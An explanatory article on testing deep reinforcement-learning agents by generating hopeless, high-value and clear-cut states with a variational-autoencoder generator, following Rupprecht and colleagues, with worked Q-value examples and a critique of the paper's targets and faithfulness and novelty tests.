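# Generating States to Test What a Reinforcement-Learning Agent Has Learned

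## What an agent's value estimates say about a situation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, meets a new situation and acts again. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most recent agents are neural networks that turn raw input, such as camera images, into a choice of action. The numbers inside the network do not show designers what the agent has learned, and designers cannot watch the agent in every situation it might meet.

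Researchers can examine the values that a trained agent assigns to its possible actions and search for situations where those values form a revealing pattern: the agent rates every action highly, rates every action as bad, or rates one action far above another. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) used a second neural network to generate such situations, and tested the idea on 50 Atari games and a driving simulator.

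### A car with three actions

For example, an agent might drive a simulated car that can keep its speed, brake, or steer into the next lane. Several times a second, the agent receives a *state*, the situation it faces at that moment, given here as a few camera images. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can specify a single action or give each action a probability. In this example, the agent earns a reward of 0.25 for every step of progress, while a collision brings a penalty of 10 and ends the run.

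What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the total reward from a state onwards, with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 does the shrinking:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Rupprecht and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95 for their Atari agents, so a reward twenty steps away is weighted at about 36 per cent. An endless clear road is then worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 to the car. If the car crashes after ten more steps of progress, the return is about −4. If it crashes after a hundred, the return is still about 4.9, so at ten decisions a second, a certain crash ten seconds away barely changes the value. Anyone interpreting an agent's values should first know its discount factor, because it limits how far ahead those values reach.

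A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the return that follows if it takes a given action in a given state. Because this estimate averages over everything that might happen next, quite different prospects can have the same Q-value. In the car's case, a Q-value of 2 could describe a traffic jam in which the car creeps forward at 0.1 per step, or a gamble with a four-in-five chance of a clear road and a one-in-five chance of an immediate crash.

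### Two kinds of agent

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the *deep Q-network* in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600 home console. The network takes in the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way anything is moving. It outputs one Q-value for each available action, of which each game has between 4 and 18. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for some random moves to explore.

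The training rule, Q-learning, adjusts each estimate using the reward and state that follow the action. Suppose the network's estimate for "keep speed" is 4. The car keeps its speed, receives a reward of 0.25, and reaches a state where the highest estimate for any action is 2. The new target is 0.25 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15, and training lowers the old estimate towards it. Over millions of steps, the effect of a crash or a prize spreads back to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

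Q-values from different agents do not share a scale, so a value of 5 is high or low only compared with the same agent's other values in the same task. During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so the network could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. They used the same network design for all the games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

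*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of the *actor-critic* agent in which the network instead gives a probability for each action (the actor) and one value for the state as a whole (the critic). For the car, that might be 90 per cent keep speed, 8 per cent brake and 2 per cent steer, with a value of 2. The critic's value is enough to look for states that the agent rates as good or bad overall. It is harder to tell whether the choice of action matters, since a policy can favour one action with near certainty even when the choice makes almost no difference to the outcome.

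Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) note in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that training for return alone may produce a policy so deterministic that every state looks critical. They therefore used a method that also rewards randomness, which teaches the policy to act at random wherever the action makes little difference. They still found Q-values more reliable than action probabilities, because the policy could exploit quirks of the environment to appear more random. Their method learns Q-values alongside the policy. For an agent that has only a critic, they suggest trying each action for one step and using the critic to estimate the value of the resulting state.

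### Reading the numbers

Here are three states in which the car might find itself, with invented but consistent Q-values.

| Situation | Keep speed | Brake | Steer | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, next lane free | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Lorry across both lanes, very close | −4 | −4.2 | −4.1 | 0.2 |
| Slow traffic, oncoming cars in the next lane | 2 | 1 | −3 | 5 |

The open road is a *high-value state*, one in which the agent rates even its worst action highly. A collection of such states shows what the agent has learned to pursue. Mnih and colleagues gave an early example from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Over 30 frames, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. A newcomer to the game could infer from that curve alone that hitting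 enemies earns points. But the curve covers only one short scene, chosen for illustration, and doesn't show how the network values the rest of the game.

With the lorry across the road, even the best action rates as bad, which makes this a *hopeless state*. States of this kind show which dangers the agent's estimates register, and the gaps can be as informative as the contents. If a large and varied set contains lorries, walls and red lights but never a cyclist, the agent may have learned nothing about cyclists. (Or the method that produced the set may be unable to produce cyclists, which one has to rule out first.)

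The traffic scene is a *clear-cut state*, one where the agent values the best action far above the worst. It shows where the choice matters by the agent's estimate, and a person can then check whether it does matter there and whether the agent ranked the right action highest. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that treats stopping as critical at red lights, at a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and at an empty crossing. One potential passenger sees the empty crossing and refuses the ride. Another accepts, but notices that the critical states include no pedestrian away from a crossing, and decides to keep a hand near the wheel in such places.

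Researchers use the wider term *critical state* for any state where the choice of action matters a lot, but they measure how much it matters in different ways. Rupprecht's group compares the best action with the worst, while Huang's value-based measure compares the best with the average. Action values of (2, 2, −3) and (2, −3, −3) have the same gap of 5 between best and worst, but the best action exceeds the average by about 1.7 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. So Huang's measure gives more weight to states with only one good action than to states with only one bad action, while Rupprecht's weights both equally.

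### What an average score leaves out

Researchers usually judge an agent by letting it run many times and averaging its score. In Seaquest, the 2013 network averaged 1,705 points, more than twice the score of the best earlier learning method in the comparison, while an expert human player reached 28,010. The gap suggests that the network lacks something large, but average scores do not identify the *missing behaviour*, something the task requires that the policy does not do.

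An average over random runs can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least N runs to be confident that an agent fails less than once in N runs. If a carmaker decides that one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, it needs at least that many miles of random testing to be confident in the car. The paper's simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have about a 90% chance of seeing no falls. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident learns little about which situations it still cannot handle.

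A test that repeats the training conditions may never require the behaviour an agent has failed to learn, so more testing does not always help. In the Atari version of Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Agents trained on the game learn to infer the ball's position from that paddle, and they score well. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made this cue unreliable by freezing the opponent whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, yet performance falls. Across 15 games with such changes, most of them simplifications, even the most robust image-based agent lost more than half its performance on 10. Human players, who had also practised only on the originals, improved on 13, though some of their gain may come from extra practice because they played the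 changed versions last.

In the Pong case, maps of the image regions that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes its play look sound. Q-values would mislead in the same way on any state in which the paddle and ball line up as they did in training. Only a state that breaks this alignment exposes the shortcut, so for anyone studying an agent from the outside, the choice of test states matters as much as the choice of what to measure.

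### A prediction that may be false

Q-learning is known to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 2, and the network estimates them at 3, 2 and 1. The errors average to zero, but the training rule uses the highest estimate, so the target for the preceding state is calculated from 3 instead of 2, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reported that the deep Q-network overestimates substantially in some Atari games. The 2013 work had tracked the average predicted value as a measure of progress because it rose more smoothly than the score, but this finding makes that measure less reliable, since predictions that rise smoothly may still be too high.

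Double DQN, the remedy in the 2015 paper, uses the current network to pick the best next action and an older copy to rate it. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this only partly removes the overestimation bias. The Atari agents that Rupprecht and colleagues examined used Double DQN, so their Q-values are probably better than the original network's, but not free of the bias. Searching for the highest-rated states adds another bias because the search, like the training rule, favours whatever the agent overrates.

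An agent may also rate a state as hopeless because it has never learned the way out, even though a better policy could easily escape. A state is *unwinnable* only if no policy could succeed from it. This depends on the task, so the agent's value estimates alone cannot establish it.

### Where test states come from

The simplest source of states is a recording of the agent's past runs. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses the agent's Q-values to pick important states from those runs and shows each one with the moments before and after it. Every state it picks really occurred, which is a considerable advantage, but it cannot pick a situation that never came up in the recorded runs.

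A *generator* can produce states that are not in the recording. It is a model trained on recorded states (10,000 frames in Rupprecht's experiments) that turns a short list of numbers into a new state. Researchers search over those numbers for states that the agent rates in the desired way. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that someone could have found one of the flaws they reported by going through all the training frames, but argue that a handful of generated samples is far quicker to review and can include scenes that the frames do not. However, a generated state may be impossible. In a related line of work, which alters a state until the agent would choose a different action, Saulières shows a generated scene from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

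The remaining option is to search a simulator's starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues chose the shape of a race track or the humanoid's initial pose, ran the agent from there, and recorded whether it crashed or fell. They chose which starts to try using a predictor trained on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, assuming that the finished agent fails in related ways. This method requires a simulator that can start from chosen conditions, a definition of failure, and a full run for every test, but it lets the tester observe what the agent actually does instead of relying on its Q-values.

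## How a generator and a target function produce a test state

Searching a simulator takes a full run for every test. Rupprecht and colleagues (preprint 2019; International Conference on Learning Representations 2020) search without running the game or simulator. Their program generates an image, passes it to the trained agent, and alters the image until the agent's outputs form the pattern the tester wants. The search does not change the agent. The method works with any training algorithm, as long as the program can trace how the agent's outputs depend on its input.

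### Why changing pixels directly fails

Such an image is usually made for a neural network by *activation maximisation*, which uses the *gradient*, a list of how much an output would change if each input number rose slightly. To make an image that a classifier scores highly as a dog, a program starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the "dog" score, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. With some extra rules to keep the image smooth, this works well for classifiers.

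Activation maximisation works badly for agents that play video games. When Rupprecht and colleagues tried it on a deep Q-network, the search produced a *fooling example*, an image that drives the output to an extreme but resembles nothing in the environment. They tried the usual remedies, including penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image, and randomly shifting, rotating, scaling or cropping it, but none gave a meaningful picture. They write that they found no earlier use of activation maximisation on reinforcement-learning agents, although *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) had already connected a collection of trained Atari agents to Lucid, a software package that draws such images.

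Part of the difficulty is the size of the search space. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 7,056 brightness values, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The agent has only received game screens, so training did not make its outputs sensible on other images.

The preprint's explanation for this failure is that the agent's visual features are too simple to rebuild a game screen from. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article from 2020, reports a similar failure with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. When the researchers generated images to maximise the activation of the network's neurons, they got "featureless clouds of color" for every layer but the first. They suspect that the agent identifies objects using visual shortcuts, such as arrangements of a few pixels, which work reliably on real screens but unpredictably on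 other images.

If that is right, more visual variety in training should help. The CoinRun researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork and added noise to its images, but the pictures were no better. They point out that an agent could still use shortcuts to solve the altered game, so this result is inconclusive. Under both accounts, a search needs outside information about what a game screen looks like.

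Recorded screens are one source of test states. For CoinRun, the researchers searched a few thousand observations and displayed the patches that activated each feature most strongly. This method avoids fooling examples but can't produce new screens. A generator can produce new screens, though it allows much less freedom than controlling every pixel directly.

### A generator built from the agent's own play

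Rupprecht and colleagues based their generator on the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress and restore images. The *encoder* turns a frame into a short description, and the *decoder* turns the description back into a frame. Because the description is much shorter than the frame, the networks can restore frames well only by learning what the frames have in common. In Pong, for example, the background never changes, so a good description needs little more than the positions of the ball and the two paddles.

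The description has 100 dimensions. For each dimension, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, so a frame corresponds to a small cloud of points. To pick a point from the cloud, an autoencoder of this type draws random noise z from a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) and computes μ + σz. The decoder has to restore the frame from this slightly shifted point. Neighbouring points therefore tend to decode to similar frames, which makes a gradual search possible. The space of all these points is called the *latent space*.

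The 10,000 training frames come from the agent's own play, with one action in ten chosen at random. At the console's 60 frames a second, that would be less than three minutes of play, or about eleven if the recording keeps every fourth frame. The random moves take the agent slightly off its usual paths but not to parts of the game it rarely gets near, so if the agent always dies on the first level, the generator has no examples from the second.

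Atari agents of this type receive greyscale frames, but people find colour easier to read. The generator therefore produces colour frames, and a fixed weighted sum of the colour channels converts them to grey for the agent. This conversion must be smooth so that the search can later trace the agent's outputs back through it. If an agent takes in several images at once, the generator must produce all of them. In one of the driving experiments, each generated state consists of eight frames.

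### What training makes the generator preserve

A plain variational autoencoder produces blurry images and tends to leave out small objects, which are often the ones that matter. The ball in Pong might cover four of the 7,056 pixels. If every pixel counts equally in the reconstruction error, leaving the ball out barely increases that error. An agent that sees only such reconstructions loses games it would otherwise win.

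Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained the generator to minimise a sum of three terms:

L(s) = Lₚ(s) + ηLₐ(s) + λKL

The term Lₚ measures how far the restored frame differs from the original, pixel by pixel, and gives more weight to pixels that influence the agent. The weights add up to 1 across the image and come from a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly each pixel affects an output of the agent. If the map puts 30 per cent of the weight on Pong's ball, leaving the ball out increases Lₚ by roughly 500 times as much as it would with equal weights. In eight randomly chosen frames of Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

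Saliency maps have a poor reputation as explanations. Earlier work cited in the preprint found that some saliency methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights. The preprint acknowledges this weakness and uses the maps only to decide where the generator should be accurate, for which even a rough map is useful.

For a deep Q-network, the preprint's formulas base the map on the highest Q-value, so it could leave out objects that matter only for the other actions. In the earlier traffic example, the car's best action is to keep its speed, and the oncoming cars matter mainly for the value of steering into their lane. The map might therefore give those cars little weight.

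The term Lₐ can make up for this because it sums the squared differences between all the agent's outputs on the original frame and those on the restored one. If the Q-values for keeping speed, braking and steering are (2, 1, −3) on the original and (2, 1, 0) on a restored frame that has lost the oncoming cars, the term is 3² = 9, and training pushes the generator to put the cars back. The term also discourages restorations that look right to a person but change the agent's response. However, Lₐ covers only reconstructions of recorded frames, and the search will also visit latent points that correspond to no recorded frame.

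Both of these terms depend on the agent, so a gap in what it has learned can cause a gap in what the generator can produce, which makes it harder for a tester to find the agent's gaps. If an agent's outputs do not respond to cyclists at all, the saliency map gives cyclists no weight, and Lₐ is no larger when the generator leaves them out. Training then does little to make the generator draw them. To check for this, a tester can give the generator recorded frames that contain cyclists and see whether the cyclists appear in its output.

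The last term, KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's cloud of points with a standard bell curve in every dimension. For one dimension it equals

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and grows as the cloud moves away or narrows. With σ = 1, a mean of 2 costs 2 and a mean of 3 costs 4.5. This pressure packs the recorded frames together around the centre of the latent space, so that a random point near the centre usually decodes to something like a game screen. Without it, the frames could lie in scattered islands, and a random start would probably fall between them.

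In all their experiments, Rupprecht and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 0.0001. How much each term matters also depends on the scale of the agent's outputs, because Lₐ grows with their square. That term would affect the generator far more for an agent whose Q-values run into the hundreds than for one whose values stay below 5. Training made 2,000 passes through the 10,000 frames in batches of 16, or 1.25 million updates, and took about four hours on one Titan Xp graphics card. The researchers add that longer training would give sharper images for some visually complex games. Since two of the three terms use the agent's outputs, each new agent needs a new generator.

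### The search, step by step

Once the generator is ready, its weights stay fixed, as do the agent's. What the search adjusts is x, a list of 100 means and 100 spreads that takes the place of the encoder's output. It looks for an x that makes this quantity, called the energy, as small as possible:

E(x) = T(agent's outputs on the decoded image) + αR(x)

T is the *target function*, a score that the tester chooses. R is a *regulariser*, a penalty that keeps the search near the part of the latent space the generator was trained on. It is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in training, applied to x, and α sets its strength.

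1. The program picks a random starting point in the latent space.
2. The decoder turns that point into an image, and the program converts it to the format the agent expects.
3. The agent processes the image and gives its outputs, such as one Q-value per action.
4. The program computes the target from those outputs and adds the penalty.
5. It traces the gradient of the total back through the agent and the decoder, to find how each number in x would change it.
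6. It moves every number in x a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the decoded image is the test state. Each round requires one forward and one backward pass through two networks. A new random start gives a new state, and the tester repeats the search until there are enough states to compare.

For the car, a search for a hopeless state might begin with a random stretch of open road that the agent rates at 5. The gradient shows which changes to x would lower that rating. Over many small steps, a lorry might appear ahead and get closer, until the agent rates every action at about −4. The program has no built-in rule that lorries are dangerous. It adds the lorry because the generator can draw one and the agent's ratings fall when it does.

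If α, the strength of the penalty, is too large, the search stays with typical frames and barely changes the agent's ratings. If it is too small, the search can leave the region that training covered, where the decoder may produce any image and fooling examples can return. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report α or the number of search steps, so reproducing their results from the preprint alone would take some trial and error. But they used the same settings for every game in their supplement, and they show four randomly drawn samples there for almost every search, which leaves little room for picking the best images.

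Random starts do not guarantee variety. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of activation maximisation, notes that searches from different random images often converge on similar results, even when a neuron responds to several different things. For instance, a face-detecting unit in CaffeNet, an image classifier, responded to both human and lion faces. The survey's remedies include adding noise at every step, rewarding distance from an earlier result, and grouping the training images and starting a search from each group's average. The preprint relies on random starts and the regulariser, which pulls each search back towards the crowded centre of the latent space. If adding lorries is the easiest way to get a low rating, most searches may produce lorries and miss a rarer danger that the agent also recognises.

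The search can also start from a real state rather than at random. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) encodes a real state and moves through the latent space in a direction that makes a different action more probable. The differences between the original and resulting images suggest what would have led the agent to act differently. This helps a tester understand one particular decision, while a random start is more useful when the tester doesn't yet know which situations deserve attention, because it only requires specifying a pattern of outputs.

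(The idea of searching a generator's latent space was not new in 2019. As the preprint acknowledges, researchers had already used it to visualise image classifiers. The additions were the training terms based on the agent and target functions for values and actions.)

### Turning "every action is bad" into a number

A hopeless state is one where even the best action rates as bad, so the obvious target is the highest Q-value, which the search should lower. But the plain maximum depends on only one action at a time. The search would push that action's value down until another took the lead, then switch to the new leader, and so on. Rupprecht and colleagues use a *soft maximum* instead, a weighted average of all the Q-values in which higher values get far more weight:

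T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

Here q is the list of Q-values, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly the average favours the top. The traffic scene from the earlier table has the values q = (2, 1, −3) for keeping speed, braking and steering. With β = 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005, so

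T⁻ ≈ 0.728 × 2 + 0.268 × 1 + 0.005 × (−3) ≈ 1.71

This is somewhat below the true maximum of 2, because the second-best action also counts.

High-value states need the opposite, a *soft minimum* that the search can raise. Reversing the sign of every Q-value turns the lowest into the highest, so the same formula serves again:

T⁺(q) = −T⁻(−q)

For the traffic scene this gives about −2.90, close to the true minimum of −3. The target for clear-cut states is the difference between the two:

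T±(q) = T⁻(q) − T⁺(q)

which comes to about 4.60, against a true gap of 5. A weighted average can never lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so T± never exceeds the true gap between the best and worst actions.

How close it comes depends on β. With β = 5, the traffic scene scores about 4.99, while with β = 0.1 it scores only 0.92, because all three actions then count almost equally. How much each action counts depends on the product of β and the Q-values, so a β that works for one agent may be far too low for another whose Q-values are ten times smaller. The preprint gives no value for β.

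The supplement adds two simpler targets. S⁺ is the sum of all the Q-values, and S⁻ is its negative. Dividing S⁺ by the number of actions gives the return the agent predicts if it takes one random action and then acts as usual. T⁺ is stricter than S⁺. The values (9, 9, −6) and (4, 4, 4) have the same sum, but T⁺ is much higher for the second set because every action is good.

This is how the three invented driving situations score with β = 1.

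| Situation | Q-values | T⁻ | T⁺ | T± | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, next lane free | 5, 4.8, 4.9 | 4.91 | 4.89 | 0.01 | 14.7 |
| Lorry across both lanes, very close | −4, −4.2, −4.1 | −4.09 | −4.11 | 0.01 | −12.3 |
| Slow traffic, oncoming cars in the next lane | 2, 1, −3 | 1.71 | −2.90 | 4.60 | 0 |

As intended, T⁻ is lowest for the lorry, T⁺ is highest for the open road, and T± is highest for the traffic. But T± shrinks the small gap of 0.2 on the open road to about 0.01, so its scores are better for ranking states than for measuring how much is at stake in each.

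A search can also raise the Q-value of a single action, such as moving left or braking. This resembles activation maximisation for one class of image, but a high value for "left" doesn't mean that the agent prefers to go left. On the open road, the agent's Q-value for steering is high, at 4.9, but it would still keep its speed. To find states where the agent prefers an action, the target should subtract the values of the alternatives. This affects the interpretation of one of the preprint's best-known findings, about a submarine that fails to surface for air, because the finding is based on images from single-action searches.

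Kung Fu Master, a game in which the player fights off attackers from left and right, shows what the three main targets produce. According to Rupprecht and colleagues, the search for high-value states found scenes with many easy points to score, and the search for clear-cut states found scenes with enemies on both sides, where the order of attack matters. The search for hopeless states produced a scene with no enemies. The player is safe there, but the agent expects few points because there is nothing to hit. "Hopeless" means only that the agent predicts a low return, which can happen without any danger to the player when rewards come mostly from hitting things.

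### Which way to push each target

The search in the preprint uses gradient descent, which lowers the energy. That suits T⁻, since a hopeless state should have a low soft maximum. It also suits the single-action target, which Rupprecht and colleagues define as −Q for the chosen action, so that lowering the target raises the Q-value.

Minimization, as printed, doesn't suit the other target functions. Lowering T⁺ would reduce the agent's rating of its worst action and lead to states with at least one terrible option. Lowering T± would shrink the gap between the best and worst actions and lead to states where the choice makes no difference, the opposite of what the text describes. The sums have the same problem. S⁺ should lead to a higher expected return and S⁻ to a lower one, but lowering them has the opposite effect.

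| Target | What it computes | The search should | State it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| T⁻ | Soft maximum of the Q-values | Lower it | Hopeless |
| T⁺ | Soft minimum of the Q-values | Raise it | High-value |
| T± | T⁻ minus T⁺ | Raise it | Clear-cut |
| S⁺ | Sum of the Q-values | Raise it | Good under a random action |
| S⁻ | Minus the sum | Raise it | Bad under a random action |
| Single action | Minus that action's Q-value | Lower it | That action rated highly |

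Implementing the formulas with gradient descent requires a minus sign in front of the four targets that the search has to raise. The regulariser keeps its sign because the search should always make that penalty small. The mistake is probably only in the notation, because the published images fit the intended directions. For example, T⁺ produces scenes such as scoring a point in Pong and overtaking a rival in the racing game Enduro.

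The preprint also lists a target called S± without defining it. If S± followed the pattern of T±, it would be S⁻ minus S⁺, which equals −2 times the sum of the Q-values. That would repeat a target already on the list and would not measure differences between actions.

### What happens when every value shifts

In the first two rows of the driving table, each Q-value for the lorry is exactly 9 lower than the corresponding Q-value for the open road. T⁻ and T⁺ also fall by 9, S⁺ falls by 27 because it adds up three actions, and T± stays the same. This pattern holds for any list of Q-values. Adding a constant c to every Q-value multiplies each exponential in the soft maximum by e^(βc), and this factor cancels when the formula divides by the sum of the exponentials. The weights stay the same, so the average shifts by c and the difference between two such averages does not change.

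T± therefore does not distinguish good situations from bad ones. A state with values (12, 11, 7) scores the same as the traffic scene with (2, 1, −3), even though the agent expects to do well in the first state whichever action it takes. A tester who wants risky choices could combine T± with a target that keeps the worst action's value low.

The other consequence is that errors in the agent's estimates can affect some searches more than others. If the agent overrates every action in every state by the same amount, no search is affected, because the order of the states stays the same. An error that varies between states can mislead a search. Suppose the agent overrates all three actions by 4 whenever a bridge is in view. A search for high-value states will then favour states with bridges, and the tester may conclude that the agent has learned to seek bridges out. A search for clear-cut states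 with T± is unaffected, because the error is the same for each action and cancels out. The error no longer cancels if the agent overrates one action more than another, which is quite likely in Q-learning because it calculates from the highest estimate.

### Agents whose outputs are not returns

All these targets assume that the agent predicts a return for each action, which an actor-critic agent does not do. Rupprecht and colleagues nevertheless applied T± to *ACKTR*, a type of actor-critic agent, using an already trained agent from a public collection. They trained a generator for it with the same settings as before. On Seaquest, the images were almost identical in quality to those for the deep Q-network and showed the submarine low on oxygen or close to enemies. In the preprint, the researchers describe these as states with both high and low rewards, and take the result as evidence that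 the method does not depend on the learning algorithm.

The generator and the search seem to carry over, though they were tested on only one game and one target. T± has to be interpreted differently, because an actor normally computes a raw score, or preference, for each action and then converts the scores into probabilities. A difference of 3.8 between two scores means that the agent is about 45 times as likely to take one action as the other, as in the earlier example of a car that keeps its speed with a probability of 90 per cent and steers with 2 per cent. The difference does not measure how much return the agent would lose by steering.

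Suppose both roads at a fork lead a car to the same place and take equally long. Training might still leave it with a 99 per cent preference for the left road because it happened to try that one more often. With β = 1, T± on the raw scores would be about 4.5, nearly as high as the 4.60 of the traffic scene, although the choice makes no difference. Huang and colleagues had warned about this weakness of action probabilities a year earlier. For ACKTR, a high T± therefore identifies states where the policy strongly favours some actions over others. This could plausibly happen when oxygen is low or enemies are nearby, but the images do not show that ACKTR expects a large difference in return.

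T± is at least well defined for an actor's raw scores, because adding a constant to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor T±. T⁻, T⁺ and the sums do change with the constant, so on raw scores they would partly measure something that doesn't affect what the agent does. Rupprecht and colleagues do not specify whether they used scores or probabilities. With probabilities, T± could never exceed 1 and would hardly grow once the policy was nearly certain.

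The critic is a sounder way to find good and bad states. It outputs a single predicted return, and the soft maximum of one number is that number, so T⁻ reduces to the critic's estimate. The preprint's driving experiments probably used this method, since they searched for states where another actor-critic agent predicted a low return. Clear-cut states are harder to find, because one value per state doesn't show how the actions compare. The one-step trial that Huang and colleagues suggested does not help, because a simulator cannot take a step from a picture that it did not produce. To generate clear-cut states for an actor-critic agent, a tester would need to train an extra network to estimate the agent's Q-values, and the search would then depend on that network's accuracy.

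## Tests of whether generated states are faithful, new and possible

The search ends with an image that produces the pattern of agent outputs the tester wanted. Three properties determine what the tester can learn about the agent from this image. It should be *faithful*, meaning that the agent reacts to it as it would to the same scene in the real game. It should be *new*, meaning that it shows a situation absent from the recorded frames; otherwise the tester could have searched those frames instead. And it should be *possible*, meaning that an agent in use could encounter the situation. An exact copy of a recorded frame is faithful and possible but not new, while a Pong screen with two balls is new but impossible. Rupprecht and colleagues tested the first two properties but not the third.

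### Playing on restored frames

To test faithfulness, Rupprecht and colleagues placed the generator between the game and the agent. At every step, the encoder compressed the real frame, the decoder restored it, and the agent used the restored frame to choose its action in the real game. A perfect generator would leave the agent's score unchanged, so a drop in score shows that the restored frames lack something the agent uses.

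The researchers compared three generators: a plain variational autoencoder, one that gives extra weight to the pixels that influence the agent, and the full method, which also penalises changes in the agent's outputs. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

| What the agent receives | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames from the plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
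| Frames from the version with weighted pixels only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. With the plain autoencoder, the agent goes from winning comfortably to losing, because the autoencoder mostly leaves out the tiny ball and the agent can't reliably return a ball it can't see. Weighting the pixels recovers 12 of the 22 lost points, and the penalty on the agent's outputs recovers the other 10.

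Even a score of −8 is far better than the −21 of an agent that never returns the ball. The plain autoencoder may have kept the ball in some frames, or the agent may have inferred the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which is large enough for the autoencoder to keep. Blüml and colleagues found that other Pong agents inferred the ball's position this way.

In Atlantis, where the player defends a city with fixed guns, even the plain autoencoder preserves 88 per cent of the score. The full method comes out one point above the original agent, presumably by chance. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so small differences elsewhere in the table, such as the rise from 26 to 31 in Q*bert, could also be partly due to chance.

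In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. The full method recovers only 5 of the 38 points that the plain autoencoder loses in this game, and the agent scores less than half as much as it does on real frames. One misread enemy can end a run, so the low score doesn't mean that half the restored frames are wrong. But the agent clearly depends on something that the generator drops or distorts, although we can't tell what it is from the score alone.

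This makes generated Q*bert states poor evidence of what the agent has learned, though they can suggest what to check in the real game. A dangerous enemy might be missing from them only because the generator draws it too badly for the agent to recognise, and a low rating could be caused by a smudge in the image.

The Pong result is much more reassuring, but the test covers only three of the 50 games and leaves out Seaquest and the driving simulator, which supplied the paper's main examples of flawed behaviour. It also uses reconstructions of real frames, whereas a search can end at a latent point that no real frame maps to. Finally, it detects only changes that affect the agent. A generator can score just as well if it leaves out an object the agent ignores, or replaces the ball with a faint pattern that the agent reacts to but a person would overlook.

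### Distance from the nearest recorded frame

To test novelty, Rupprecht and colleagues found the training frame closest to each generated driving scene by mean squared pixel difference. They then counted a pixel as different if any of its channels differed by more than 25 per cent. Of the generated scenes, 99 per cent differed from their closest frame in more than a tenth of the pixels, 73 per cent in more than a fifth and 16 per cent in more than three tenths. On average, a scene differed in 25 per cent of its pixels, which the researchers consider high because the road, buildings and sky have much the same layout everywhere.

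These figures rule out a generator that only replays its training frames, but a frame with different pixels can still show the same situation. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cropped 50,000 small photographs, moved the cropping window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked up the nearest original for each shifted crop. A shift of two pixels, which a person would hardly notice, was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour. A model that had only stored shifted copies of its training images would therefore pass a nearest-neighbour test.

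The same mistake is easy to make with driving scenes. When a car moves a metre along a familiar road, almost every edge in its camera image shifts slightly. The generator's blur also changes the pixels around each edge. If the 25 per cent threshold is relative to a pixel's own value, a change in brightness from 8 to 11 on a scale of 255 counts as a difference, though nobody would see it.

Rupprecht and colleagues report no comparison with a fresh drive on the same roads, which would provide a useful baseline. If frames from that drive also differed from their nearest training frames in a quarter of the pixels, the generated scenes would be no newer than ordinary driving.

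The pixel count can also miss novelty. Moving a four-pixel ball across a Pong screen changes only about eight of its 7,056 pixels, or 0.1 per cent, but can determine who wins the point.

The researchers acknowledge that pixel distance is "not very meaningful" for retrieving similar frames, because the background dominates it. So for one generated Seaquest frame, they also found the training frame closest to it according to the target function. That training frame showed the submarine in a similar situation, with the enemies in different places. This comparison is more informative because it concerns the objects in the game, but it is a single example, and a new arrangement of familiar enemies is only modestly novel.

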